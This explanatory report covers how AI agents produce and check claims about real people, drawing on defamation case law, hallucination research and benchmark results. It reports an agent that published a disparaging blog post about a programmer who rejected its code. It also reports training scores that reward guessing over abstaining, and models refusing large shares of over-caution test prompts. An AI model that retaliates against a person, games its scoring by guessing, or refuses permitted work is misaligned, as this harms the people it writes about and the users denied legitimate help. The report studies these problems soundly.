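# How autonomous AI agents should verify claims about real people

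## What counts as a claim about an identifiable person

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out tasks for someone. It uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Agents write code, fill in forms and book travel. They also post text online, such as company profiles, news summaries, reviews and replies in public discussions, and much of it is about real people. An agent may write that a doctor holds a licence, that an executive sits on a board or that a programmer treated a colleague badly. Readers may hire, avoid or shame the person because of it.

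Verifying a claim about an identifiable person means checking it against evidence independent of the text that makes it. Editors and judges have long argued about how much verification a claim needs before publication. Their rules are the natural starting point for agents, although nobody developed them with agents in mind. The *operator* is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it instructions and accounts. The *developer* is the company that builds the AI model or product. The *subject* is the identifiable person a claim is about, other than the operator or the reader.

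### Agents and chatbots

*ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, defines an agent as a system that keeps its state between interactions, makes plans of several steps, uses outside tools and services to carry them out, and acts without a human approving each step. Chatbots lack the tools and lasting state that this definition requires. The distinction is less clear in commercial products. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and found that a single chat window can offer anything from plain question-and-answer to autonomous action on the web, so a user may not foresee which requests will have effects outside the chat.

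Action without approval is the part that matters most for claims about people. When a chatbot produces a false statement about somebody, the user who asked reads it first and can check it or discard it. An agent with a website login can publish the same statement without any human having read it. Staufer and colleagues write more generally that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. Six of the 30 products they examined let a business deploy agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involved while the task runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that autonomy makes it harder for humans to intervene before a failure does damage.

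*When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026) describes a real case in which a programmer rejected an AI agent's suggested fixes to computer code. The agent then wrote and published a blog post disparaging the programmer, and sent the programmer the link. Readers of such a post may not know that software wrote it, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI involvement by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied.

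A model's good behaviour as a chatbot is weak evidence that it will behave well as an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which agents complied with harmful requests more often than the same models did as chatbots. A developer who has seen a chatbot refuse to smear someone should probably test separately whether the agent also refuses.

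### Qualifications, affiliations and conduct

A claim is one statement about a subject that evidence can show to be true or false. Claims about people fall into three kinds, which differ mainly in what it takes to prove them. Suppose an agent is writing about an invented engineer, Marta Quill.

"Marta Quill is a licensed structural engineer" is a claim about qualifications. The licensing body's register normally shows whether it is true, provided that the entry is for this Marta Quill and the licence is still in force. An agent can check degrees and military service in much the same way, because an institution keeps the record.

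"Marta Quill works for Harrow Bridges" is a claim about affiliation, a category that also includes memberships, board seats, ownership and political ties. The evidence is more scattered. The employer can confirm the job, a company filing may list a director, and a recent staff page gives some support. Affiliations can also end without an announcement, so a claim that was true in March may be false in June.

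"Marta Quill faked the load tests on the Tarn Street bridge" is a claim about conduct. There is no register of what people have done, so the best evidence is a court judgment or a disciplinary decision. Without one, someone has to work from documents and witnesses, and hear Quill's side. Conduct claims usually take the most work to check and do the most damage when they are wrong.

Real AI output mixes these kinds of claim. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss a suit by an American filmmaker and activist over 22 statements that he attributes to Google's AI products. The judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true at that stage, and no court has yet tested them, though Google does not contend that the statements are accurate. Nearly all the statements concern conduct, and several of those depend on a claim of another kind.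 One based accusations of exploitation on an invented career in the adult film industry, and two relied on an ex-wife who does not exist. About a third asserted only that other people had *accused* Starbuck of something. That is a separate claim and needs its own proof, since a filed complaint shows that an accusation exists but not whether it is right.

An agent also can't tell from a task's topic which kinds of claim will turn up in it. James Keene, an author and television producer, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that a question about his net worth produced a claim about his conduct, namely that his name "refers to a criminal". A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. His allegations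 remain unproven.

So an agent should check each claim within a sentence separately. The noun phrase "disgraced former state engineer Marta Quill" implies that Quill is an engineer, that she used to work for the state but no longer does, and that she committed some unspecified misconduct.

### Identifying someone without a name

American courts ask whether a statement is "of and concerning" the person who complains about it. A name usually answers the question, but the law does not require one. The Digital Media Law Project's *Who Can Sue For Defamation* gives the example of a statement that a local policeman who recently had a car accident had been drinking on duty. The mention of the accident identifies the policeman to anyone who knows about it.

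Whether a statement is about a particular person depends on how a reasonable reader would understand it, not on what the writer meant. vLex's *Section 5.18 Identification of the Plaintiff* (2016) traces this rule to a 1916 Missouri case. vLex's *§ 6.4.4.3 "Of and Concerning" the Plaintiff* explains that the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, goes further and requires only that the recipient reasonably took the words to refer to the plaintiff, even if the recipient was mistaken. So evidence that nobody instructed an agent to write about Quill does not show that the text is about someone else.

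Thinly disguising a person also does little to prevent identification. Stern's *Guess Who?* discusses a memoir with a hard-drinking student called "Bart O'Kavanaugh", which drew attention when Brett Kavanaugh was a nominee for the US Supreme Court. Kavanaugh never sued, but if he had, a court would first have had to decide whether the character was him.

It is harder to tell whether a statement about a group identifies its individual members. Courts have often let members sue when the group has 25 or fewer people, though the Digital Media Law Project describes this as a common guideline, not a firm rule. In a 1952 case over crude sexual claims about staff at the department store Neiman-Marcus, 15 of its 25 salesmen had a valid claim, but 30 of its 382 saleswomen did not. Wording also matters. The North Carolina Press Association contrasts two cases from that state. In the older one, a letter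 blamed whiskey and prejudice for the way 11 jurors had voted, and one of the jurors, who was not named in the letter, sued and won $1,500. In the other, a court in 1996 dismissed claims over a statement about "someone" in a group of nine because the word didn't identify a particular person.

A statement about an organisation can count as a claim about the people in it, but does not always. Defamation Update, a New Zealand legal guide, warns that readers may take criticism of a group as aimed at its leaders. New York Appellate Digest (2016), however, reports a case in which three individuals failed to show that an accusation against the club where they worked referred to them. Defamation Update suggests testing doubtful cases by letting other people read the draft and seeing whether they can work out who it is about. For an agent's text, it would be sensible to give these test readers a search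 engine, since real readers will have one.

The opposite problem is a name that identifies too many people. According to the US law firm Haynes Boone, the technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 after its Bing search engine, using ChatGPT, confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The conviction was real, but attributing it to the wrong man made it a false claim about his conduct. The court sent the dispute to arbitration.

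### Fact, opinion and implication

Only statements of fact can be true or false, so only they can be verified in the ordinary sense. "Quill never calculated the load" is a statement of fact, while "Quill's bridges are ugly" is a judgement of taste that no evidence could refute. New York Appellate Digest (2013) reports that the test in New York is whether a reasonable reader could conclude that the words were "conveying facts about the plaintiff".

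Context can therefore change whether the same words count as a claim. *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first thoroughly reasoned American decision on defamation by AI, arose after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to Haynes Boone, one of its three grounds was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, given the product's warnings and the contradictions in the answer itself. The journalist had confirmed within 90 minutes that the statement was false. Someone who reads the same sentence in a finished article on an ordinary website sees no such warnings or contradictions, which is a reason to doubt that the ruling would protect an agent's published text.

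Many sentences mix opinion and fact. "Quill is a fraud" sounds like an insult in a shouting match but like a factual accusation in a report on failed inspections. When a harsh opinion suggests that its author knows a damning fact, it is safest to treat that fact as the claim and check it.

True statements can mislead too. Suppose Quill left Harrow Bridges in March to care for a parent, and in April auditors found money missing from a department where she had never worked. An agent writes: "Quill left the company in March. A month later, auditors discovered that funds had disappeared." Both sentences are accurate, but together they imply that she stole the money. Lawyers call this defamation by implication, and *The Plaintiff's Case*, a University of Oregon teaching outline, lists it as a form of defamation. Images can also create false impressions. Quinn Emanuel reports that in a class action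 filed in January 2026 against the AI company xAI, the plaintiff contends that sexualised images from its chatbot Grok falsely appeared to be real photographs of her. A checker who reviews one sentence at a time will pass the lines about Quill, so the list of claims must also include the conclusion a reader will draw.

### The elements of defamation

Defamation law deals with false statements that injure a reputation. The details vary between countries and between American states, but a plaintiff in the United States generally has to prove that a defamatory statement about them reached a third party through some fault of the defendant and caused harm.

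A statement is *defamatory* if it tends to lower a person in the eyes of a reasonable member of the public. Many false statements don't do this, so if an agent gives Quill's graduation year as 2009 instead of 2008, the error is worth correcting, but she has no defamation case. Someone suing for defamation usually has to prove that the statement is false. According to the University of Oregon outline, public figures must always prove this, and private people must prove it when the matter is of public concern.

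*Publication*, in the technical sense used here, means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. A message that only Quill sees does not count, but an email to one client does. Publication can be hard to prove with chatbots because the conversations are private. Starbuck's main evidence of a large audience is output from Google's AI that put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that Starbuck could not reasonably accuse the system of fabrication and then rely on its figures. Adams let the allegation stand for now because it was possibly true, but noted that it might be difficult to prove later. The judge also cited a federal appeals ruling under which courts presume that somebody has read an article in a circulated periodical. An agent's post on a public website seems much closer to such an article than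 to a private chat.

*Fault* roughly means carelessness when the subject is a private person, and knowing or reckless falsehood when the subject is a public figure. Canadian law is stricter on publishers because, as Reingold and colleagues explain, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness or intent.

A plaintiff may have to prove *harm*, or the court may presume it. Under the doctrine of defamation *per se*, some categories of statement are considered so damaging that the plaintiff does not have to show a specific financial loss. Starbuck has sued on that basis. The presumption does not always settle the question, and Walters lost partly because he admitted that ChatGPT's statement had not harmed him.

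Companies can sue as well. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar firm with 200 employees, sued Google in 2025 over AI-generated text that said the state's attorney general was suing the firm for deceptive sales practices. The firm says that the statement was false and that customers cancelled contracts, and it seeks more than $100 million. A federal court returned the case to the Minnesota courts in January 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel. An agent that checks claims about people but not businesses would leave its operator exposed to such lawsuits. An accusation against a small firm also often reflects on its owner.

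### Why the AI is not the defendant

The defendant in each of these suits is a company. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that lawmakers and courts had treated AI systems as objects wherever they had ruled on the point. An object cannot hold duties, bear responsibility for harm or, in the legal sense, speak. They compare AI with a dog, which can injure someone but whose owner is held responsible. They concede that this classification is an awkward fit for software whose words surprise even its makers, but still think it is the best one available for present systems.

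Courts and legislators have mostly treated people and companies, rather than AI systems, as legally responsible for what those systems do. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a legal wrong related to defamation, because the chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information. A California statute that took effect on January 1, 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*), though they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Adams held that Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice by the individuals at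 Google responsible for the publication, meaning that they knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It is less settled which people and companies should answer for an agent's post, and in what shares. Google has not conceded that AI output can be defamatory; it assumed so only for the purposes of its motion.

Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of an AI firm have proposed an "artificial intelligence company", a legal entity through which an autonomous system could run a business, sign contracts and be sued in the entity's own name. In Fortune (2026), they argue that this would give injured people a defined entity to sue for damages. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that one of the two would run the scheme and the other founded the firm building it. Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects legislators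 to receive a bill in 2027. If it passed, a person defamed by such a business would still be suing a company, but no human would be in charge of it.

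## How AI systems come to make false statements about named people

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts existing text well. This process does not involve looking up facts, so a model can fluently finish the sentence "Marta Quill is a" even if its training text never mentioned her.

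*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes factuality, which is whether a statement is true of the world, from faithfulness, which is whether it matches the material the model received. An agent that copies Quill's job from an outdated staff page is faithful to the page but makes a false statement. If it adds a correct job title that the page doesn't contain, the statement is factual even though it isn't faithful. Comparing a draft with its sources therefore catches some errors about people but misses those copied from the sources.

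### Fabrication when a model has little data

Models reproduce facts about famous people fairly well because the training text repeats those facts thousands of times. When a person appears in that text once or never, the model has little information about them, but it still predicts each next token from what usually follows similar names and questions. The result has dates, places and job titles like a real biography, and a reader can't tell the two apart from the text alone.

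In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb published the answer in *AI hallucinations: ChatGPT created a fake child murderer* (2025). According to the answer, Holmen's sons, aged seven and ten, were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and a court sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. None of this happened, but the answer had his home town and the number and sex of his children right. Those details identified him to anyone who knew him and made the rest easier to believe. Holmen said he was most scared that somebody could read the answer and think it was true.

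noyb searched newspaper archives for a namesake or a similar crime and found nothing to explain the answer, so a mix-up with another man seems unlikely. Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly where the story came from. One plausible account is that news articles giving a private person's full name, town and children are often about crimes or deaths. Once an answer has started like such an article, every sentence makes the next one more likely: dead children suggest a culprit, a culprit suggests a trial, and 21 years is Norway's ordinary maximum prison term. ChatGPT has since gained web search, and noyb found that it no longer called Holmen a murderer, though the data-protection complaint that noyb filed in March 2025 argues that the false material may still be inside the model.

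In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, estimate a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after this first stage of training. The estimate relies on an old result in statistics, that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. The model has no information about a new person's birthday, so a guess will be wrong about 364 times in 365. The bound assumes that the model answers every question and that its probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text.

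"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test involving one of its authors, Adam Kalai. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for his birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

### Why training can reward a guess

Later stages of training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of making a false statement, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will end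 up with one that guesses.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and abstaining earns zero. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by guessing, so it does better to abstain. Guessing and abstaining have the same expected score when the model's confidence equals *t*.

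Declining to answer can greatly reduce the number of false statements a model makes. In September 2025, OpenAI reported results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%. The two models had nearly the same knowledge to draw on, but o4-mini made about three times as many false statements.

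Researchers disagree about whether fabrication can be eliminated altogether. Cossio relays a mathematical argument that it can't. The argument treats truth as a function *f* with one correct output for each input, and a model as a computable function that training revises in stages. For any such model, one can construct an *f* that every stage gets wrong somewhere, by going through the stages in order and defining *f* to disagree with each on some input. Cossio concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage errors. The proof is of little help in checking a claim about Quill, because *f* is constructed only to make the model wrong, the proof doesn't give an error rate, and "I don't know" counts as an error whenever *f* has another answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program which answered from a fixed database and otherwise declined would never fabricate anything. Developers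 don't sell such a program because it would be much less useful.

### Why private individuals are more exposed

Most facts about private people appear in the training text once or not at all, and some developers filter out even more of them to protect privacy. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from a project led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The developers remove personal information from the training data and discourage the models from memorising text word for word. The models should therefore nearly always decline to answer questions about ordinary people, and any answer they do give deserves suspicion.

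Few readers would notice an error, either. If an AI system wrote that a serving prime minister was in prison, thousands of people would know it was false, but a prospective client who reads that Quill has lost her licence has nothing to compare the claim with. Holmen found the murder story only because he asked about himself, and he could not know whether a neighbour or an employer had asked before him.

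The early well-known cases involved people with some public standing. In 2023 Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, learned that ChatGPT had produced a false claim that he sexually harassed a student on a trip to Alaska that never took place. He heard of it from Eugene Volokh, another law professor, who had asked ChatGPT for at least five examples of harassment at law schools, with quotations from newspapers. Asking for a minimum number of examples makes a model less likely to answer that it has fewer. In the same period, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, found that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for bribery that he had in fact reported.

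### Merging two people or firms

A model can also give someone the wrong role in a real event. Hood was a whistleblower in the bribery scandal, but the model described him as an offender. A model learns which words tend to occur near which names, without storing a unique identifier for each person. A whistleblower's name occurs near "bribery", "court" and "prison" about as often as an offender's does.

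Something similar may explain the output in the Keene lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, in one version for the murders of three women, and that in June 2026 an overview placed him in Butner, North Carolina. In *Black Bird*, the television series about Keene, the FBI sends him into a prison to befriend Larry Hall. Hall is in fact serving life without parole, for a kidnapping. Mixing up the two men would produce most of these statements, though no court has found that this happened.

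People with the same name are even easier to confuse, as the technologist Jeffery Battle discovered. A search for a name returns pages about everyone who has it, and a system that summarises those pages together describes several people as one. Systems can also confuse firms in the same trade, because articles about one often mention the others.

An AI-generated article can falsely accuse someone it doesn't name if it is published with their photograph. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning found his picture on Microsoft's MSN site above an article headlined "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct", though he has never faced such a charge. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprint of a New York Times report from November 2025, explains that an Indian news site had used a chatbot to produce the article and had added his photo. MSN then showed it to readers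 in Ireland. Fanning sued both companies, and the case was pending at the time of the report.

An outsider often cannot tell a merger from a fabrication. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac alleged that an AI-generated summary credited him with convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child online, and with a place on the national sex offender registry. The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reports that he dropped his suit in August 2026. The convictions could have come from another man's record or been fabricated. The distinction matters to a checker because, after a merger, a search will turn up real court documents that appear to confirm the claim, and only a detail such as a birth date or a middle name will show that they belong to someone else.

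### Errors that survive a web search

Many AI systems now search the web before answering, and most agents can. The system turns the question into search terms, retrieves some pages, and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer. This supplies facts that training did not, and it probably prevents many fabrications like the one about Holmen. But the model still writes by predicting likely text, and it can make errors even when the retrieved passages are accurate.

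One common result is overstatement. When a model summarises, it often drops qualifiers first, such as "alleged", "according to a former client" or "some". Suppose a page reports that a client has accused Quill of skipping an inspection. The model may shorten this to "Quill skipped an inspection", which reads like an ordinary summary but states the accusation as fact. The model may also fill gaps with details that usually appear in similar stories, adding charges to an investigation or a settlement to a lawsuit.

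An AI system can read its sources correctly and still make a false statement because they are out of date. A model's training text stops at some date, and unless the system searches, its answers describe the world as it was then. Searching helps only if it finds the newer page. If prosecutors charged Quill in March and a court acquitted her in June, there may be forty articles about the charge and two about the acquittal. An agent that reads the top five results may well write that she is awaiting trial, even though each article was accurate when it was published.

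The most deceptive error is a real citation that does not support the claim. A link beside a sentence shows only that the system retrieved the page, or that a later step matched the page to the sentence because both were about the same thing. The page may not contain the claim. In Turley's case, ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. When reporters at the Post later put Volokh's question to Microsoft's Bing, which could search the web, Bing repeated the accusation and cited a real article in which Turley explained that the accusation was false.

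Keene alleges that Google cited Wikipedia for the claim that he had received a life sentence, when the Wikipedia article said no such thing. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that a Munich court likewise observed that an overview's cited sources did not support its claims. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites older studies in which general-purpose models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of answers to checkable questions about US federal court cases. Research tools from two legal publishers also hallucinated, in more than 17% of queries. Current models are much better, but the comparison suggests that access to good documents reduces such errors without eliminating them.

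### Wolf River Electric

The best-documented example concerns a firm. On September 2, 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar contractor, found that Google's AI Overview described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, though the attorney general had never sued it. The overview also listed misleading promises about savings, high-pressure selling and hidden fees.

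Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), served on Google together with its complaint, goes through the four sources that the overview cited:

- An article in the Minnesota Star Tribune about homeowners who faced large hidden fees. It did not report any suit by the attorney general against Wolf River.
- A customer review on Angie's List, which had nothing about a lawsuit or hidden fees.
- The attorney general's own announcement of a lawsuit in April 2022. It listed ten solar-related parties, and Wolf River was not among them.
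- A report on that lawsuit by KROC News, which named the companies and lenders involved and never mentioned Wolf River.

The lawsuit against other solar companies was real, and so were the pages about Wolf River. Judging from the citations, the overview appears to have combined them, but Google has not published an account of how its system produced the text. The details also changed with the search terms. One version dated the suit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third called Wolf River a lender, which it is not, and mentioned court-approved settlements that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. A checker who ran the search twice with different terms would have had reason to doubt the overview before opening any links.

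People describing this case can easily overstate a source, too. The marketing news site PPC Land wrote that none of the cited sources mentioned Wolf River, but its list of those sources included a Better Business Bureau review that Wolf River's complaint describes as a review of the company.

Wolf River's customers did not need creative prompts to get misleading output from Google. When someone typed the company's name, Google's autocomplete offered "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" as searches. Some of the resulting overviews included advice to take complaints to the attorney general, and the company says that several customers did. Responding to Robby Starbuck's suit over other output, Google's spokesperson said that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something misleading, which is a fair objection in some other cases.

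The complaint lists losses from early March 2025. A customer cancelled a $39,680 solar system on March 3, citing lawsuits he had found on Google. Another cancelled a $150,000 system after March 5, even though Wolf River's chief executive had told that customer the statements were false. On March 11 a non-profit organisation withdrew from a solar project and a lighting project together worth about $174,000. These three losses total roughly $364,000, while The Star reports $388,000 in terminated contracts. Another prospective customer turned down a $26,400 proposal. Four of the firm's officers are also plaintiffs, and according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, some overviews named them, if the exhibits are accurate.

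Wolf River put its lost sales for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. No court has tested those figures. The case went back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). That is the latest reported step, and it did not address whether Google is liable.

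A search in November 2025, eight months after the lawsuit began, still produced the claim, although Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem once it knew. By then the claim had also spread to pages that people had written. In February 2025 a Reddit user posted that the attorney general was suing Wolf River over hidden fees. An agent looking for a second source might count that post as confirmation, when it was probably a copy of the original error.

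### What the measured error rates cover

The best-known measurement for people specifically is PersonQA, a set of questions that OpenAI wrote about people, with answers drawn from public information. In its system card for the models o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
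| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The first two columns are OpenAI's figures. The others are calculated from them, assuming that the denominator is all the questions and that "neither" means no answer. The newer o3 gave more right answers than o1 but also twice as many false ones, which OpenAI attributed to its making more claims overall. The scores also depend on the test set-up. OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 36% for o4-mini, instead of 48%, when it compared the model with its open models gpt-oss-120b (49%) and gpt-oss-20b (53%) on their release in August 2025.

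All of these models are now old. OpenAI also published GPT-5's results on FActScore in August 2025. In this test, a model writes short biographies and a grader checks each factual statement in them. On this and two related tests, GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. The error rate is calculated over statements in text the model wrote, which is much closer to what an agent publishes. But the biographies are of people with Wikipedia pages, who are the easiest to get right.

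More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It launched in 2025 with 6,000 questions on subjects from law to software engineering, which models answer without searching the web. Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

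The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of abstaining, so a rate of 59% or 50% does not mean that 59% or 50% of the model's answers were false. Suppose one model gets 60% of all questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50%. It gives false answers to 20% of the questions, and a quarter of the answers it gives are false. Another model that gets only 20% right and has a rate of 25% also gives false answers to 20% of the questions, but half its answers are false. The second model would be the worse source despite its better rate. The rate measures willingness to guess, and the gap between 4% and 59% shows that developers still differ enormously on the behaviour that Kalai and colleagues describe. Few of the questions are about individuals, and presumably none are about people like Holmen.

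The Apertus developers tested for false statements about private people in manual checks before releasing version 1.5 in October 2026. They used a two-stage prompt to try to get the models to invent a lawsuit against a real person. They also tried to get the models to write a biography that identified somebody but was wrong about their life. The tests were in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Xu and colleagues report that the models refused the great majority of biography requests, and that the remaining responses came with disclaimers or could not reasonably be tied to a real person. The models also almost always rejected the imaginary lawsuit, except in Serbian, for which they had the least training text.

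This is the most relevant test, but it gives the least numerical information. Xu and colleagues don't report how many people, prompts or failures there were, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. These models also refuse readily. The finished versions refused 68% and 82% of a set of difficult prompts designed to detect excessive caution, though some of those prompts do deserve a refusal. An agent told to write a staff profile and given a search engine would be in a different position from a chatbot simply asked about a stranger.

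An operator would want to know what share of an agent's published claims about people are false. Benchmark questions need recorded answers, which tends to exclude private individuals, whereas an agent writes about whomever its task involves and chooses what to assert. Searching and checking would lower the error rate by an unknown amount, while ambiguous names and unreliable web pages would raise it. Measuring this rate would require sampling agents' actual posts, listing every claim about a person, and checking each one against records that the agent may not have seen.

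## How much care defamation law requires before publication

Courts judge defamation claims one statement at a time, so a publisher that is nearly always right can still lose a suit over one false statement. If a statement is false and damaging, the case often depends on what the publisher did or knew before publishing it. American law has two main standards of fault. A private person normally has to prove *negligence*, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. A public official or public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. English law puts more of the burden on the publisher.

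Judges developed these rules for human writers and editors and have had few chances to apply them to AI. Eugene Volokh counted nine AI defamation suits in American courts by June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The facts of the best-known ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI*, are so unusual that older cases about newspapers and politicians are still the better guide for someone running an agent.

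### Negligence and private subjects

In 1968 a Chicago policeman shot and killed a youth, and the family hired a lawyer, Elmer Gertz, to sue him. The next year *American Opinion*, the magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, ran an article accusing Gertz of helping to frame the policeman for murder. The writer called Gertz a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. Both claims were false. The managing editor made no effort to check the article and knew nothing else about Gertz, but he added an introduction telling readers that the writer had done extensive research.

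In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may choose their own standard for statements about private people, as long as they require some fault. Before then, a publisher could owe damages for a false statement no matter how careful it had been. The justices reasoned that private people deserve more protection than public figures because they have fewer ways to answer a falsehood and have not chosen to expose themselves to one. The Court also held that a private person who proves only negligence can recover damages for actual injury, but not presumed damages (which need no proof of harm) or punitive damages.

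Most states settled on negligence, though New York requires gross irresponsibility when the subject is of public concern. The lower courts had ruled for *American Opinion* because they applied the actual-malice test, and failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice. Under a negligence test, an editor would find it very hard to defend printing an accusation of crime against a stranger without making any inquiry.

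Courts have no fixed list of checks that a publisher must make. Following the Restatement, they usually consider how urgent the story was, what interest it served, how much harm it would do if false, and how reliable the source seemed. Lack of time will rarely excuse an agent compiling a company profile, because it can query a licensing register in seconds, whereas a radio station warning listeners about a gunman cannot wait for a second source. A warning that a bridge may be unsafe also serves readers better than gossip in a profile. Suppose an agent writing a profile repeats an anonymous forum post claiming that the engineer Marta Quill has lost her licence. The operator would probably struggle to defend this, because there was no hurry, the harm to her is severe, the source is poor and the register was available.

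Many American courts let a newspaper reprint a story from a reputable news agency without checking it again if nothing in the story looks wrong. Operators seem to have a weak case for giving a good AI model the same trust as long as developers tell users to check what their models produce.

Professional custom also affects how much care the law requires. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), its main brief in the Walters case, cites a Georgia decision under which the publisher's profession largely sets the standard of care, and a plaintiff normally needs an expert to explain it. Agent operators have no settled profession, so a court would have to choose a comparable one. For an agent that posts news summaries, the obvious choice is news publishing.

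Skipping a routine check can look bad even when the publisher is not a newspaper. In 1976 the credit-reporting firm Dun & Bradstreet sent five subscribers a report that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. One of the contractor's former employees had filed, and a 17-year-old whom the firm paid to read court papers had attributed the filing to the contractor. The firm usually confirmed such reports with the business concerned, but it did not confirm this one. A jury awarded the contractor $350,000, mostly in punitive damages. In 1985 the Supreme Court let the award stand without proof of actual malice, because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. *Gertz*'s limits on damages may therefore not help an operator whose agent sends a few clients a false report about somebody's private finances.

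### Actual malice and public figures

The rule for public officials comes from *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). Supporters of Martin Luther King had placed a full-page advertisement in the *Times* about the treatment of civil rights protesters in the South. Parts of it were wrong, including the number of times the police had arrested King. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, won $500,000 from a local jury, although the advertisement did not name him. Nobody had checked the advertisement against the newspaper's files, which contained articles that would have exposed some of the errors. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that an official must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, because critics of government will keep quiet if they fear paying for every honest mistake. In 1967 the Court extended the rule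 to public figures.

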